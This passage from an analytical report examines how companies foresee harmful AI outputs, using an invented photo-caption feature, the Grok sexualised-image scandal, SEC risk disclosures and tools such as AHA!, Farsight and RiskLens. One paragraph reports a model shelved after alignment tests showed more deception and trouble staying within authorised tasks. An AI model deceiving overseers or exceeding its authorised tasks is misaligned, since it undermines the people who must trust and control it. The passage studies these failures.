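The first rule fails because the picture that causes pain shows a happy moment. The second requires the woman to find and delete every picture of the man who hit her, perhaps including her only pictures of a friend's wedding. The third fails because "funny face" is not an insulting term for a disability, and the model has misclassified the palsy as a joke. The fourth fails because the son is standing in his kitchen.

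The chance that a review team includes someone with the relevant experience can be small. If one adult in a hundred had lost a child, a team of ten chosen without regard to this would have a less than 10 percent chance of including a bereaved parent. NIST suggests building teams with varied professions, demographic groups and lived experience. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, in *ECHO*, cite research suggesting that experts may narrow the range of harms considered and that laypeople may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook.

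People can often anticipate offence that they would not feel themselves. Most could work out, for example, that a bereaved mother might not want a joke about the beach. Working out that a shaved head can mean mourning is much harder, because a reviewer who doesn't already know this has no reason to look it up. Researchers have built tools to help teams imagine such cases, with mixed results.

RiskCards have a related gap, because a team that relies on existing cards will mostly find harms that somebody has already documented. Derczynski and colleagues ask for evidence of each harm or a realistic scenario, and say that a card may be unnecessary without clear evidence. Their starter set leaves out risks that other researchers had mentioned but not substantiated. These limits help keep the collection credible.

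### Scoring severity and likelihood

The team soon has more entries than it can deal with at once. A common way to rank them is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The method follows from the usual definition of risk, which NIST also adopts. The team's scores might look like this:

| Caption failure | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Score on a wider severity scale |
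|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong town | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Celebrates a former partner | 3 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Jokes about a mourning rite | 4 | 2 | 8 | 60 |
| Looks forward to a dead child's next outing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Mocks a facial difference | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100 |

Naming the wrong town is the most urgent problem by the ordinary score, and the two worst humiliations come last. One reason is that the severity numbers are only ranks. The team decided that a 4 is worse than a 2, but not that it is twice as bad. The last column replaces the severity levels 1 to 5 with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, which reverses the list without changing which failures the team judged to be worse.

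Using real quantities would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the feature writes one caption a day on each of five million phones, or 35 million a week. If 4 percent of captions name the wrong town and one in 500,000 humiliates somebody, that makes 1.4 million annoyances and 70 humiliations a week. The humiliations outweigh the annoyances only if each is more than 20,000 times as bad as a wrong town, and nobody has measured that ratio. Many people would also object to adding up the annoyances to compare them with a humiliation, because no single person experiences all 20,000 of them.

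An average likelihood also hides differences in risk between customers. Most owners have no chance of seeing a cheerful caption on a picture of their dead child. But if a quarter of the mother's old photographs show her daughter and the feature picks at random, she has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one within ten days. A likelihood score of 1 may be right for customers as a whole but is far too low for her.

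Reviewers can avoid this problem by handling severe harms through a process that doesn't depend on the score. Microsoft's template, which doesn't use a multiplied score, requires teams to state whether use or misuse of the system "could result in significant physical or psychological injury to an individual". If so, the team must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI as a Sensitive Use, however unlikely the injury is. ISO/IEC likewise include a clause on setting thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and scales of impact.

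A review can also let one very bad result fail the whole product. In its design guidance for overreliance, Microsoft counts a score of 0 or 1 as a failure whatever the overall score. The phone company could apply the same rule to humiliation. NIST also suggests recording risks that nobody can measure, and why they can't be measured, so that they stay on the list even without a number.

The drawback of such rules is that almost anything *could* cause a serious injury. In Microsoft's worked example, the hospital team concludes that all its listed uses are Sensitive Uses. If most teams do the same, the central office has to rank the cases again, and somebody there will be tempted to ask how likely each injury is.

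### Tests and safeguards

Derczynski and colleagues recommend that people probe a model by hand, run the same prompt several times, and record every attempt, including those that produced nothing bad. They also recommend choosing assessors from the groups that an output might stereotype. NIST suggests that users help with testing, that the tests cover crises and ethically sensitive situations, and that the people who run them are not directly involved in developing the model. The phone company could therefore ask people with facial differences to try the feature on their own pictures, and they would probably find the "funny face" caption in an afternoon.

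The choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of people. Stock photographs are the easiest for a developer to get, but the testers have no personal connection to the people in them, so they would pass the caption on a picture of a smiling girl on a beach. NIST warns that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a system, and suggests field tests that simulate those conditions. In this case, volunteers would test the system on their own photo collections. Even then, on the same assumption as before, a group of fifty volunteers would have only about a 39 percent chance of including a bereaved parent.

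The company could recruit bereaved parents, but it shouldn't test its captions by surprising them. It could describe the feature first, show them invented examples and ask what they would want. Some would never want to see such a picture without warning. Others might be glad to see the picture and object only to the caption.

Safeguards can be narrow or broad. A narrow safeguard, such as a button that hides all pictures of one person, deals with a situation that somebody has foreseen. The button would help the mother and the woman who left her partner if the company offers it before the first picture appears. A company could also try to detect such situations automatically, for example by leaving out pictures of people whose numbers the owner has blocked. But the mother has no reason to block her daughter's number, if the girl ever had one, and some owners would dislike automatic guesses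 about their relationships.

A broad safeguard can prevent bad captions that nobody has foreseen. A rule against commenting on faces, bodies, hair, clothes, relationships or the future would prevent all four of the bad ones here and many others. Captions like "Brighton, July 2019" would be unlikely to upset anyone, but they would be dull and would lose most of the cheerfulness the company wanted to sell. The rule also covers only the words, so the mother would still see her daughter's face without warning when she picked up her phone. Asking owners whether they want the feature, and letting them choose the pictures, would deal with more of that problem.

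### Deciding whether to launch

NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision and giving the test results to the people with authority to approve a release. The phone company might require that none of 20,000 test captions comment on anyone's appearance, that owners can hide a person in two taps, and that the feature stays off until the owner turns it on. Setting these conditions before the tests makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the launch date is close.

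Signing an impact assessment does not give permission to launch. Microsoft's template requires, at a minimum, that the product manager check that the form is complete. Reviewers confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", which can be true even if the product is a bad idea. Microsoft also wants the required approvals before development begins, when there may be no captions to read yet, and asks the team to review the assessment again before each new release stage.

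Who can stop a launch depends on how the company divides authority. A product manager can delay the feature, but may also have the most to lose from a delay. At Microsoft, teams must follow the Office of Responsible AI's guidance on reducing harms from Sensitive Uses, which gives people outside the product team a say. NIST suggests oversight by senior leaders, lawyers and compliance staff, a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures help little unless someone tells the person with authority to stop the launch about problems like the beach photograph.

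Companies sometimes stop releases. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, whose report Reuters was relaying, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Neither of these reported reasons concerned offensive or humiliating outputs. The case suggests that test results can stop a major release, but it is not evidence that a company would delay one because a caption might humiliate a few people.

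### Releasing in stages and watching complaints

A company can also approve a feature for release to a few people first. NIST mentions staged release as an option for risks that an organisation is willing to tolerate. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, used the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for its chatbot GovGPT. The agency planned a public pilot on its own website, with a standalone website or mobile version possible in later releases.

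How much a stage reveals depends on its size. Suppose again that one caption in 500,000 humiliates somebody and each stage lasts four weeks.

| Stage | Phones | Captions | Expected humiliations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 56,000 | 0.1 | 11% |
| One customer in a hundred | 50,000 | 1.4 million | 2.8 | 94% |
| Everyone | 5 million | 140 million | 280 | Almost certain |

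The staff stage would probably reveal nothing, even if the employees' circumstances were as varied as the customers', which they may not be. The second stage would probably hurt somebody, but the company might not find out. If one in ten of the people hurt complains, the company has about a 24 percent chance of receiving any complaints during the four weeks. It could then take the lack of complaints as a reason to expand.

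It should therefore look for less direct signs too. A mother who hides a picture within a second of seeing it may have found it upsetting, even if she never fills in a form. The sign is ambiguous, because people also hide blurred pictures and photographs of receipts, but a sudden rise in the number of people whom users hide would be worth investigating. The company would have to weigh this against the intrusion of monitoring how people react to their private photographs.

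Bystanders are harder to hear from. The man with facial palsy can't use a complaint button on his cousin's phone, and the former partner will probably never know that his picture appeared. NIST suggests setting up feedback channels for affected communities as well as users, and checking whether those communities know about them. The phone company could publish a contact address and talk regularly with disability and religious organisations.

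Someone also has to be ready to act on the reports that come in. NIST suggests deciding in advance what would justify switching a system off and whom to tell about a serious incident. The phone company could, for example, pause all captions about people after one confirmed case like the four above. ISO/IEC recommend repeating assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release. After the haircut complaint, the team should ask which other signs of mourning its model might mistake for a fashion choice.

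### What EU law requires

European Union (EU) law requires some of these steps, but only for certain services and systems. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and also before they introduce a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider illegal content, foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity and non-discrimination, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing a feature's design or testing its algorithms.

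A private photo collection on a phone is not an online platform, so these articles would not cover the invented feature. They could apply if a very large social network adopted it. Even then, the law concerns systemic risks, and Article 34 requires companies to consider severity and probability. A network could comply in good faith and still rank the four photographs near the bottom of its list of risks.

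The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 27 requires some organisations that use them, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

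In December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and other high-risk deadlines to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding from the start.

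The caption feature would probably not be high-risk in any case. The Act's list of standalone high-risk systems includes those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. It also includes software that infers emotions from people's faces, so a lawyer might worry about a caption such as "Everyone's so happy!" The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, exclude software that detects a smile, unless it uses the smile to infer what somebody feels.

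Some other parts of the Act already apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the transparency rules in Article 50, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026. This may stop the mother from thinking that a person wrote the caption, but it does not change what the caption says. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them and reduce systemic risks, but these developers may not know that the caption feature exists. According to Mills, the EU AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on the same date.

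The amendment goes further against one kind of humiliating output by banning "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026). Lawmakers could write the ban because the harm was already notorious and easy to describe. No comparable rule covers inappropriately cheerful photo captions, so whether anyone considers them before release depends on the phone company's procedures and how seriously its staff follow them.

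## What company records show about foresight

An organisation that reviews a product before release produces documents such as risk assessments, test results and warnings to investors. These documents are free of hindsight because they were written beforehand, but most of them stay private. The risk reports that EU law requires from the largest online platforms are partly public, as are the warnings that companies listed on American stock markets must give investors.

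### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The people shown were bystanders, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) quotes her as saying that Grok had "involuntarily undressed" her.

Grok posted many of the images publicly, so outsiders could sample and count them. The New York Times (2026) and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), each published an estimate in January.

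| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The longer period explains little of the gap, since 41 percent of 4.6 million is only 1.9 million. Sampling error explains even less. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000, which is large enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point if the classification was right. Most of the gap must come from what each count included. The newspaper counted only women and deliberately estimated low, while the CCDH included men and children and used AI to classify the pictures. Careful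 people could also disagree about whether a picture of someone in swimwear is sexualised.

The CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain. It is based on 101 images in the sample, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the classifier may also have misjudged some people's ages.

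Neither count gives the number of people harmed. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH did not analyse users' requests or the original photographs, so its total may include images of invented people and of people who had consented. According to heise online's *Analyses*, both samples came from images that Grok had made public, so they leave out any that users kept private. Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 such images in nine days.

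### What X had written down

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists these risks as illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them.

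X probably carried out no such assessment when it introduced the functions in Europe. Jones (2026), in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*, reported that a senior Commission official saw grounds to believe this. The official was speaking on the first day of an investigation, and the Commission stressed that opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome, as EUbusiness reported. X responded by pointing to a 14 January statement about new restrictions on Grok.

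X's annual risk reports are more informative because outsiders can read them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) summarises a forthcoming study of the three reports X has produced. None of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the problem under control, and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

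The image-editing feature behind the scandal appeared on 29 December 2025, so a report that X wrote before then could not have assessed it. But X had been using Grok since 2024, including to let people generate images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Reports it wrote after that could have considered what else people might ask Grok to draw.

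The "low risk" rating may be defensible, because companies often rate the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and X may have had good safeguards against material that users upload. Those safeguards might not work on pictures made by the platform's own chatbot. Vergnolle adds that X took a narrow view of child protection in its reports, dealing mostly with checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. Age checks do not protect children who appear in pictures but have no account on X.

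Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. X might answer that Grok falls outside its assessment because it belongs to xAI, but Vergnolle rejects this because of the legal and technical links between the two companies. Neither the Commission nor a court has yet ruled on her argument.

The boundary caused a similar problem in Britain, where the media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in that case, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the law treats the platform and the chatbot's developer separately, each can leave the other to write down what the chatbot might do.

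### Responses and proceedings

X first put the responsibility on its users, when its safety account posted at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that it had blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. It did not name those places.

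The Commission welcomed the changes but did not think they were enough. An official said X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. Reuters later found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

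By early December 2026, neither regulator had reached a decision about Grok. The Commission can fine X up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It had already fined the company €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but this does not affect the Grok case.

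Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how Ofcom narrowed its case in October to focus on X's duties concerning illegal content, which include writing a suitable risk assessment. Ofcom set aside X's duties to children, without making any finding on them, after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. It has not issued a provisional notice of a breach and plans another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its relevant worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

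Other chatbots could escape this kind of scrutiny. Many fall partly or wholly outside Britain's Online Safety Act, depending on whether they let users interact with each other, search the web or produce pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such images. A company therefore has to build the safeguards even if its own risk assessment did not mention the problem, and a regulator does not have to show that anyone at the company had foreseen the harm.

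National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban works are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

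Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online when the ban began, and that outsiders could not verify their safeguards. The makers of these sites know what their products do, so a better risk assessment would not change their behaviour.

### Matching incidents to warnings for investors

X's reports cover one company. *Whose Risks Count?* makes a much larger comparison, using filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can face legal action for misleading statements. Their annual and quarterly filings therefore show which risks each company was willing to name, and when.

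The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They sorted each incident into one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, toxic content or false information, then did the same for every passage about harm from AI in the risk sections of the companies' filings. AI models did most of the sorting. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages).

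For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in its latest filings before the incident, and whether it disclosed the risk afterwards. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents, which fell into four categories.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
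| Not disclosed afterwards | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents were thus of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. This share depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the types. It fell to 42 percent when they used seven broad categories instead of 24. When they counted a warning about any kind of AI harm as a match, it was still 26 percent, because a quarter of the incidents involved companies that had disclosed no AI harm.

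The share of incidents that companies failed to foresee fell most for representational harms. The researchers counted incidents of discrimination or toxic content that affected a group or society as a whole, unless the damage was economic. Companies missed 120 of 141 such incidents (85 percent) before 2024 and 2 of 62 (3 percent) since then.

The count leaves out insults to individuals, so the apparent great improvement in foresight does not show how well companies foresee a message like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy. Elsewhere, the study lists that incident as "covered" because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the general type of risk.

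### How much a general warning proves

A problem can count as "covered" even if the company's warning was very general. In January 2023, a few weeks before opening the Bing preview, Microsoft warned investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed." The researchers' models classified this as a match for the chatbot's false statements in long conversations. The warning was true, but it would not have led anyone to limit the length of conversations or read the complaints about Sydney.

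To check how common such matches were, the researchers had two AI models independently compare 94 covered incidents with the warnings matched to them. One model classified 46 warnings as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use, 43 as describing it only in general terms or for another system, and 5 as not describing it at all. The other model's results were similar. Most of the specific matches involved Tesla, which told investors that its cars had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents in the sample had a specific match.

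The fall from 85 to 3 percent could have happened without any improvement in foresight. Suppose a company has 20 incidents of offensive output every year and adds one sentence about "harmful content" to its annual filing. The next year, all 20 incidents count as covered, although neither the product nor anyone's knowledge of it has changed.

The timing of disclosures suggests that companies started warning about AI much more because it was being widely discussed than because of what their own systems had done. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 46 percent two years later. Of all the occasions on which a company started to disclose a type of risk, more than a quarter fell in the first three months of 2024, and only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

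Cybersecurity warnings are a discouraging precedent. They used to be associated with later breaches, but after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include them whatever their exposure, and the association weakened. European regulators have been stricter about general risk assessments. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes the European Commission's action against the shopping platform Temu, whose risk assessment had relied on general information about online commerce rather than examining Temu's own service. Many of the covered incidents would not count as covered if the records had to be specific to the company's own service.

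A company's staff may have foreseen an incident even if its filings had not disclosed the risk. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple before only 12 of 72, but their engineers may have identified many hazards that the lawyers saw no reason to publish. Filings exist to inform investors, and one humiliating output may be too small to affect a company of that size.

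The sample is also a poor guide to the harms that bystanders suffer most. Malicious use makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because many reports of misuse do not name the company behind the system. Most fake nudes are therefore excluded. The sample also excludes all companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Because X is missing, the filings cannot be used to check what its risk reports left out.

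After an incident, companies usually went on describing the same danger as hypothetical in their filings. They left the warning unchanged after 378 of the 845 covered incidents, and after another 368 they made only changes that added nothing about the type of risk. In 23 cases, about 1 percent of all 1,901 incidents, the company revised the warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents, or just under 2 percent.

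### Not imagined, or imagined and not acted on

A company may fail to prevent a harm because nobody there thought of it, or because somebody did and the company went ahead anyway. More imaginative reviews would help with the first problem but not the second, because the company would ignore the extra findings too.

Someone at X or xAI could very likely have foreseen sexualised images of real people. Fake nudes were already among the best-known abuses of AI. Since March 2025, British law had required X to assess the risk of illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. One of X's reports discussed child abuse material. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI knew how quickly the chatbot could do harm in public.

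Vergnolle concludes that Grok's safeguards "were not missing by accident", and that the company had removed them or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit claiming that xAI failed to use standard safeguards. X restricted the feature to paying users 11 days after its launch and announced limits on editing pictures of real people after 16 days, so at least some remedies were easy to apply.

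This evidence suggests that the company knew of the hazard and gave it little priority, but it does not establish that anyone deliberately chose to accept it. A small team may simply have been too busy to consider the new feature. X devised its restrictions during two weeks of public outrage, so they are not evidence that anyone had proposed them earlier, and the Reuters tests suggest that they did not work very well. No public document shows that somebody at X or xAI described this harm before the launch and that a person with authority decided to accept it.

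The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements is a clearer example of a company identifying a risk and not dealing with it. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta's first four annual risk reports for Facebook and Instagram identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged. The Commission also thinks Meta failed to study the scammers' tactics properly, including their use of AI to impersonate public figures. These findings are preliminary, Meta can still contest them, and fraud is a different harm from humiliation. But they suggest that a company can report a risk every year for four years without reducing it much.

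The investor filings are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. A company may repair its product and leave the warning unchanged, since the same type of risk can return in another product. *Whose Risks Count?* gives several examples of companies that acted after an incident, such as Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot My AI. These changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, and the researchers do not attribute any of them to disclosure.

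A company can also leave a product out of its risk assessment, so that nobody has to imagine what the product might do or decide whether to accept it. X's annual reports illustrate this possibility better than the other two explanations. The reports would look the same whether X left Grok out on purpose or because it honestly regarded Grok as another company's product. A rule about which products an assessment must cover would help in both cases.

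For notorious harms such as fake nudes, then, companies' failure to act or to look is a more convincing explanation than a lack of imagination. This may be less true of the cheerful caption on a photograph of a dead child. Companies don't have to report such captions to regulators, and investors would hardly be interested in them, so public records contain almost no evidence of whether companies anticipate them.

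More evidence about X may appear. Ofcom says it has used its formal powers to gather extensive information from the company. If that includes an assessment of Grok's image editing written before 29 December 2025, investigators can see which harms were listed in it and who received it.

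## Experiments with tools that help teams imagine harm

Researchers have built software to help teams imagine harms less notorious than fake nudes, such as a cheerful caption on a photograph of a dead child. A team could use it while filling in the impact assessment for a release review.

The tools use two methods. One is to give a language model a description of the planned product and ask it to list possible harms. This takes little effort and can cover situations that have never occurred, but some of the results will be vague or far-fetched. The other is to search a database of past incidents for those involving similar products. A recorded incident is harder to dismiss than an invented one, but the search can find only what somebody reported. For the phone company's caption feature, a language model might suggest a widow who sees a joke about her late husband, while a search might return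 Facebook's "Year in Review".

### Filling in a grid

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a language model and paid members of the public to imagine harms. The tool draws up a grid, a method first used to assess biotechnology in food production. Each row is a kind of person an AI system could affect, and each column is a way the system could fail. For each cell, the tool writes a short scenario addressed to the reader. In one, the reader has applied for a job and the system has wrongly judged her unqualified. The scenario ends with the words "you may be harmed because", and an online worker or a language model completes the sentence.

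For the caption feature, one row could be "guest in somebody else's photograph" and one column "treats a picture as funny when it is not". Someone who imagined being that guest could easily think of the man with facial palsy. If either the row or the column were missing, the grid would not prompt anyone to think of him.

Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on five systems, for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring employees' messages and diagnosing disease. The 98 online workers and GPT-3, an early language model, produced 4,113 examples. The researchers judged only 7 percent of these meaningless, mostly because they made no sense. That figure makes the workers' responses look better than they were, because the researchers had already rejected about 40 percent of the responses to each task and collected new ones.

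Neither the workers nor GPT-3 clearly produced a wider range of harms. In the message-monitoring scenario, the workers' answers covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm for each type of person, and GPT-3's covered 14.1. Together they covered 19.2, and the combined answers also covered more than either source alone in the other four scenarios. The combined list was about twice as long, so some of this gain would have come from adding any more answers. A fairer test would compare the combined list with an equally long one from a single source.

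The workers gave more examples of representational harm and reputational damage, while GPT-3 gave more examples of harm to well-being, lost opportunities and poor service. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so this difference may no longer exist.

The wording of the scenarios also affected the answers. When the sentence began "you may experience emotional distress because", the examples included more emotional distress or related harms. A team looking for humiliating outputs should therefore probably ask about humiliation directly. But the grid covers only system failures. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out malicious use, which causes much of the harm to bystanders.

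### Warnings while people build

Many people now build AI features by writing instructions to a language model, and they may never fill in an impact assessment. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts warnings into the software where people write those instructions. It displays news articles about similar incidents, and a language model suggests how the feature might be used, who might be affected and what harms might result. The builder can edit these suggestions or add to them.

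Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. Next, they examined a program that detects toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's advice on imagining harm with a published list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

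Fourteen people used each tool. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number barely changed for those who had used the guide. All three groups had practised between the two tasks, so practice alone does not explain the difference between them.

To check whether longer lists just contained more trivial or improbable harms, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which tool the participant had used. Four of the seven had co-written the study. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly, but the raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage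 a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality, in either direction.

The change in how participants thought is more encouraging. At first, most started by considering technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. After using any of the three tools, more started by considering who would use the feature and in what situation. Farsight had the strongest effect, and also prompted the most participants to consider people who had never used the product. One participant said he had begun by protecting the AI company and only later thought about its users.

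Participants found the news articles less useful than Farsight's other features, partly because the articles were often only loosely related to the application. Someone building a mathematics tutor, for instance, might get general reports about chatbots that make things up.

### Ranking past incidents

RiskLens, a more recent tool, tries to find better matches between products and past incidents. For this tool, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. For a given product, RiskLens ranks the incidents by relevance, shows the top five and adds an invented scenario of how something similar could happen.

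The ranking compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. A match adds a fixed number of points, which is larger for some features than for others. RiskLens then adds points for similarity between the two written descriptions and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(β₁*m*₁ + β₂*m*₂ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β_text × *s* + *b*)

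Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 otherwise. Each β is the weight of a feature, *s* is the similarity of the descriptions and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Neither σ nor *b* affects the order of the incidents, so the weighted sum is enough to rank them.

Suppose the phone company enters its caption feature and the database contains two candidates: an invented incident in which a phone's AI model wrote misleading summaries of text messages, and "Year in Review". The weights below are from Tang and colleagues, but the matches and similarities are made up for illustration.

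| Feature | Weight | Message summaries | "Year in Review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 1 | 0 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 1 | 0 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 1 | 0 |
| Target users | 0.650 | 1 | 1 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 1 | 0 |
| Mode of interaction | 0.489 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.503 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
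| Weighted sum | | 5.66 | 3.54 |

The message summaries rank far higher than "Year in Review", the incident the team most needs to see. "Year in Review" loses points because Facebook used simple software on a website, which had nothing to do with why the album hurt Eric Meyer. Even identical descriptions would add only 0.503 to the score, less than half of what a match on technology adds.

In response to comments from people who had tried the tool, Tang and colleagues later added 13 features, including the kind of harm, the way the system failed and the vulnerable groups affected. If "Year in Review" matched the caption feature on these three and the message summaries did not, the new weights would make the two sums nearly equal, at 3.95 and 4.02. But RiskLens uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer a product's features from its description. GPT-4o could match "Year in Review" with the caption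 feature on harm to bereaved people only if it already predicted that a cheerful photo feature could hurt them.

### What the 86 percent measures

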